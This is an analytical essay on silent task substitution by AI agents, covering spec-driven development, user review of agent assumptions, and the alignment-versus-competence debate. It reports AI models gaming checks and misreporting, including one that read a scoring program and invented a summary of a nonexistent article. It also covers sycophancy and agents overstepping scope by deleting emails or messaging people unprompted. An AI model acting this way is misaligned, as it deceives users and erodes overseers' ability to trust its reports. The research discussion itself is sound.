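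Examples can still be easier to judge than general rules. Lahiri describes a formal specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had rated as strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but did not require all the shared elements to be included, so an empty list would always have satisfied it. A single test rules that out by requiring the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 to give 2, 3. However, a few examples do not specify the correct result for other cases, and Lahiri lists side effects, changing data and large programs among the unsolved problems for this approach.

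### The debate over written specifications

A written specification can combine restatements, assumptions, plans and tests in one document. In specification-driven development, programmers and agents write this document first, usually in ordinary language, and the agents build the software from it. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, distinguishes three levels. A team may use the specification only to guide the first version of the code, update it alongside the code, or edit only the specification and generate all the code from it.

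Supporters argue that specifications matter more as code becomes cheaper to produce. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, expect a return to the detailed planning that many software teams gave up around 2000. Agents have made building software much cheaper, and developers see less of the code, so more depends on what they tell the agent to build. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, argue that the better AI becomes at writing software, the more people depend on good specifications. They write that an experienced developer might question a contradictory requirement, while an AI system may turn it into plausible code. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) adds that specifications restore the accountability within teams that casual instructions to an agent tend to erode.

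The usual reply is that nobody can specify everything in advance. Sirqueira and Faciroli accept that requirements are always incomplete, and they warn of "specification overfitting", in which software satisfies its specification but not the need behind it. This is an example of Kimball's right answer to the wrong problem, where the specification itself states the wrong problem. Tacit knowledge is missing from a specification for the same reason it is missing from a request.

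*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for both sides from interviews with 21 practitioners, online discussions and 266 public software projects. Some practitioners found that reading an agent's draft showed them how it had understood the request and what they had not yet decided. But their intentions kept developing as they built, and some who had only a vague idea made a prototype first. This is easier when code takes little effort to produce, because people can try a version and throw it away.

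Most of the practitioners thought specifications made agents more reliable, although they could not separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team compared the two approaches and reported that using specifications took two to three times as many tokens and about twice as long. The team could not show that the code was better.

A specification can also become outdated. If it limits login sessions to 30 minutes and the code allows 60, the agent may not have followed the specification, or someone may have changed the limit later without updating the document. An automatic check can find the mismatch, but a person has to decide which number is right. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, it can repeat a single misunderstanding in all three.

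The argument that specifications matter more is therefore persuasive, but longer specifications are not necessarily better. A specification prevents a substitution when it settles a point the agent would otherwise have got wrong and someone who knows the intended task has checked that point. An estimand helps in the same way.

### Whether users read and correct what they see

Researchers have little direct evidence of how often, in ordinary use, people read a declared assumption, notice that it is wrong, and correct it. Most of the evidence comes from small studies of programmers.

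In Agarwal and colleagues' interviews, most users who had not built a specification tool themselves read only parts of the specifications or had other agents review them. Some toolmakers and a few other users read every specification in full. In the public projects, automated accounts wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications, though people may have discussed the specifications elsewhere.

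In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) measured whether users knew what their software did. Fourteen programmers added features to a conference management system, using Claude Code for one task and an experimental tool called Aporia for another. Both tools ran on the same model. Claude Code wrote a plan for the programmer to approve, while Aporia asked yes-or-no questions, kept the answers in a short list and wrote tests for each answer. Afterwards, without looking at the code, the programmers described the rules they had implemented.

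When participants used Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described conflicted with what the code did, compared with 4.7% when they used Aporia. One participant believed unrelated users could see nothing about a paper, but those users could open the PDF. Some of these conflicts may have been coding errors rather than misreadings. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the list from that of the questions, which led people to make about three times as many decisions.

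Several participants had not paid close attention. One realised while filling in the survey that they had approved Claude Code's plan too carelessly, and another admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of Aporia's questions. Eleven of the 14 said they did not always engage with the tests. Participants used the list of decisions much more, and Kasibatla and colleagues attribute this to the list being easy to skim.

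The share of substitutions that users catch depends on how many declarations they read, as well as how many the model makes. As a rough example, suppose a model declares 90% of its substitutions, and users read half of those declarations and recognise the problem in 60% of the ones they read. They would catch 27% of the substitutions. If the model declared every substitution, they would catch 30%. If it still declared 90% but users read 80% of the declarations, perhaps because each was one short line beside the result, they would catch about 43%.

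## Whether it is a failure of alignment or of competence

Questions, restatements and tests can expose a substitution whatever its cause, but a developer needs to know the cause to train a model to stop making substitutions. A model that misreads requests has to get better at working out what people want. If a model knows what the user wants but does something else without saying so, a better understanding of users won't fix the problem and could make its substitutions more convincing. It is easy to call this second case misalignment, but whether an honest misreading also counts depends on what "alignment" means.

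### Two ways of using the word

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do. He had proposed this definition in 2018 to describe an assistant's motives rather than its knowledge or ability. In one of his examples, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to get what the person wants, even though it is wrong about what that is.

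Under Christiano's definition, an aligned assistant can also fail to ask a question when it should. It considers how much a choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying a question would be, and it can misjudge any of these. So a model that misreads the manager's question and reports 20% has made a mistake, but it is not misaligned in this sense.

Under other definitions, alignment depends on the result. Terry and colleagues describe the goal of alignment as getting an AI to produce the intended outcome without undesirable side effects, so by their definition even a misread request is an alignment problem. They also cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who points out that an AI could be aligned with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Work can match one of these and miss another. For example, a payment module that charges customers twice may follow the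 shop owner's instruction but harm the owner's interests.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists misunderstanding the task under "misaligned goals". Its example is an assistant that deletes every file when the user says "clean up my desktop". It lists a wrong medication dosage under "execution errors", because in that case the assistant understood the task. Liu and colleagues call their subject "outcome alignment" but describe it as an ability that developers should build into the next generation of models.

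### How far the case for a separate category goes

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call substitution, but there are also arguments that it differs from an ordinary lack of skill.

Substituted work passes checks for false statements, which distinguishes it from hallucination, but we can't infer a motive from this. Kimball's statisticians also gave correct answers to the wrong problems, and nobody would conclude that they were working against their clients.

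A better argument is that skill can make the failure worse. As a model improves at arithmetic, it makes fewer ordinary mistakes, but if it divides by the wrong group, it gives the answer to the wrong question more reliably. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward. If the reward is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what the designer intended, while a poorer algorithm misses that solution and stays closer to the intended one.

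Interpreting a request is also a skill, and stronger models tend to guess more of a user's unstated requirements correctly. Getting better at carrying out tasks makes substitution more dangerous only when a model's interpretation of requests doesn't improve as much.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to describe the difference. They divide models' errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is inconsistent from one attempt to the next. For a numerical answer, the usual formula is:

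mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 40%. One model gives 20% every time, so its bias is 20 points, its variance is 0, and its mean squared error is 400. Another gives 20% half the time and 60% the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 400, which makes its mean squared error the same.

Bias shows that a model's error is systematic, but it doesn't show that the model was pursuing a wrong goal, even though a consistent wrong answer looks that way. The analyst who misunderstood the baby swing was trying to help, and he would probably have written down variable speed on every attempt.

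What would fix the error also matters. The agents in *Ambig-DS* needed information about the user's intent, while those in Liu and colleagues' benchmark could have worked out the missing requirements from the project. After the simulated user reported that a requirement had failed, frontier models left it unfixed through the next two submissions in 40% of cases. The same models met 84% of those requirements when the original instruction stated them. They could usually write the code, so their failures look like a lack of skill in working out the rule behind the complaint.

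These arguments justify separate tests and remedies for substitution, but they don't show that an honest misreading is misalignment in Christiano's sense. Critics of the narrow definition worry that calling a problem "competence" rather than "alignment" makes it sound less urgent. The worry is fair, since a payment module built on an honest misreading can still charge thousands of people twice. Christiano has accepted that a definition shouldn't be used to rank research problems.

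The definition's greater weakness is that it is hard to apply. Developers cannot directly observe what a model is trying to do, and the boundary between misunderstanding what a user wants and pursuing something else is unclear.

### Could the model tell, and did it say so?

Two easier questions help sort the cases. The first is whether the model could tell that the user wanted, or might well have wanted, a different task from the one it did. The second is whether it told the user about the substitution.

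| | It told the user | It did not tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| **It could tell** | An open departure, which may or may not be justified | The best candidate for misalignment, if the model really noticed |
| **It could not tell** | A misreading that the user can correct | A hidden misreading, from lack of skill or lack of information |

A model may say nothing about a substitution because it cannot tell that it has made one. The agent that received the medical question without the word "tonsillectomy" showed neither bad motives nor poor skill in missing the operation, which had not come up in the conversation. If it had come up earlier and the agent had overlooked it, lack of skill would be the natural explanation.

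A model that routinely states its method, for instance by telling the manager which group it divided by, can disclose even a misreading it cannot detect. It is as mistaken as a model that doesn't state its method, but it is less likely to mislead.

When a model knows that it has changed the task and says so, the reason for the change still matters. If the file covers only customers who complained, giving the manager the available figure with an explanation is good work. If the model had all the records and chose the other percentage because it took fewer steps, it was honest but was not trying to do what the manager wanted. By Christiano's definition, this could be misalignment.

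The charge of misalignment fits best when the model knows it has answered a different question and stays silent. An assistant that is trying to help would expect the manager to want to know that the 20% figure answers another question. But a model that "could tell" may have noticed the problem, or it may have missed a problem it would have noticed if it had looked. GPT-4 tends to mention many flaws only when asked about them, which suggests that it often had not looked, and this is closer to carelessness than to concealment.

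A claim of misalignment therefore needs evidence of what the model noticed. Some models in the mechanics study described a contradiction and then marked the problem "solved", so they had clearly seen it. Even then, a model may misjudge what the user needs to know. The case for misalignment is stronger if the model is silent mainly when silence improves its score.

### Specification gaming

The pursuit of a score defines specification gaming, in which a system satisfies an objective as literally stated without achieving what its designer intended. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course went in circles hitting the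 same blocks instead of finishing the race.

In both silent task substitution and specification gaming, a model works competently but doesn't produce the intended result. But substitution doesn't require the work to earn a high score or satisfy the literal wording of the task. The manager's 20%, for example, doesn't answer the question as worded. Specification gaming also doesn't have to be silent, since anyone watching the race could see the boat going in circles. Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in how the designer stated the task, whereas a model can substitute a task even when the request is clear.

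Failures of alignment and competence overlap when a model gives an answer that the checker will accept and doesn't say that it differs from what was asked. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested this with a set of tasks whose descriptions were in separate files, one of them empty. The prompt explained that a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right basic format. An answer to the empty task counted as gaming only if it passed the check and did not say that the description was missing. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the file was empty, read the scoring program and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

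Here the model knowingly stays silent, but it also states a falsehood by inventing a summary, so this is not a pure case of substitution. In another of their experiments, which comes closer, a model had to solve a programming problem, but one of the test cases expected a wrong output. A program could pass them all only by producing that output instead of doing what the problem described. The default instructions let the model decline to submit code if it noticed a mistake. The researchers counted any program that passed as gaming, even if the model pointed out the faulty test case, but only the cases where it didn't would be silent substitution.

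Training appears to contribute to the behaviour. In a comparison of four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the later version gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average rise was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase reflects skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

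All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. If gaming came only from haste, more reasoning should have reduced it. But the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning, and every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming.

"Reward hacking" is often used as a synonym for specification gaming, but *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes one usage in which the term applies only to undesired behaviour that scores highly on the reward used to train the model. Nobody can diagnose reward hacking in this sense from behaviour alone, because it depends on the model, its training reward and what the developers wanted. A user who sees the unexplained 20% cannot know whether training rewarded such answers.

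A system can also pursue the wrong goal competently without exploiting a faulty score. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When researchers replaced the expert with one that went in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe that it was losing reward. DeepMind calls this goal misgeneralisation. The agent resembles a language model that treats an unusual question as a familiar one, except that the agent had no user to inform.

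### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues class it as a form of specification gaming in which the user's approval is the score. A sycophantic reply and a reply to a substituted question can both satisfy a user who would object if they knew more, and training on people's immediate reactions could encourage both.

Silent task substitution differs from sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to the user's views, often by agreeing with something false. Substitution need not depend on what the user hopes to hear, and the user may not welcome the substituted answer.

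If the manager had added, "I suspect hardly any of them complained first," a model might choose 20% because the lower figure supports that suspicion, which would be sycophancy. Changing the hint would help test this. If the model gives 40% when the manager expects many complaints and 20% when the manager expects few, it is responding to the manager's opinion. If it gives 20% both times, a misreading is more likely.

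### When a good assistant should depart from the request

Some of the best work an assistant can do departs from the wording of a request, so not every departure is misalignment. If a shop owner asks for a module to "pay again" after a timeout, an agent that first checks whether the payment went through has departed from the wording. It has not substituted a different task, because it has done what the owner intended.

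Literal obedience makes an agent predictable and leaves decisions with the person who gave the instruction, but it also carries that person's mistakes into the work. Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should instead treat an instruction as evidence of what the task requires, alongside the project's code and records.

An agent can be too confident in its own reading of the evidence. When the developer wanted a small database change and got a full migration workflow, the agent was also looking beyond the instruction. Treating instructions as evidence works only if the agent still gives them heavy weight, especially as evidence of what the user does not want.

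OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the assistant to consider the intent behind a request's wording, but not to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. In a separate explanation of the document, OpenAI says that models working as agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling the effects of their actions.

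A simple compromise would let the agent depart from the request as long as it discloses that it has done so. The agent could tell the shop owner, "I check whether the first payment succeeded before charging again, because the logs show that it usually has." An owner with a reason to want something else could then object, so the agent would not need to be certain that it was right.

This rule should not cover every small choice. A list of all the assumptions behind a reply would bury the important ones, and OpenAI tells its models to assume ordinary, reasonable goals instead of asking trivial questions. The rule also does not settle whose intention counts. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give only hints, and a student asks it to solve the problem. The approved reply starts with a hint and does not explain the restriction. The model does a different task from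 the one the student intended, but the student can see that they have a hint and not a solution.

### When disclosure is not enough

Telling the user after an irreversible action may be too late. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. An agent that deleted the emails and then described exactly what it had done would be honest, but the user might already have lost something they needed.

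Disclosure also cannot give an agent permission it never had. OpenAI requires its models to stay within the scope the user has agreed to, even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. The model has to propose the wider action and wait for approval. If it messages the colleague and only then tells the user, the user has had no say in the decision.

The failure may harm people other than the user. If an agent warned the shop owner that its module might charge some customers twice, the customers would not have seen the warning, and the owner's acceptance would not make it right to charge them twice.

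A user may also approve a disclosed change without thinking about it, as some programmers did when they clicked through an agent's questions. OpenAI warns that requiring approval for every step could train users to confirm everything automatically. In its example of a business trip to London, the assistant instead asks for corrections and approval once, before booking anything. It first sets out the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the traveller prefers non-stop flights.
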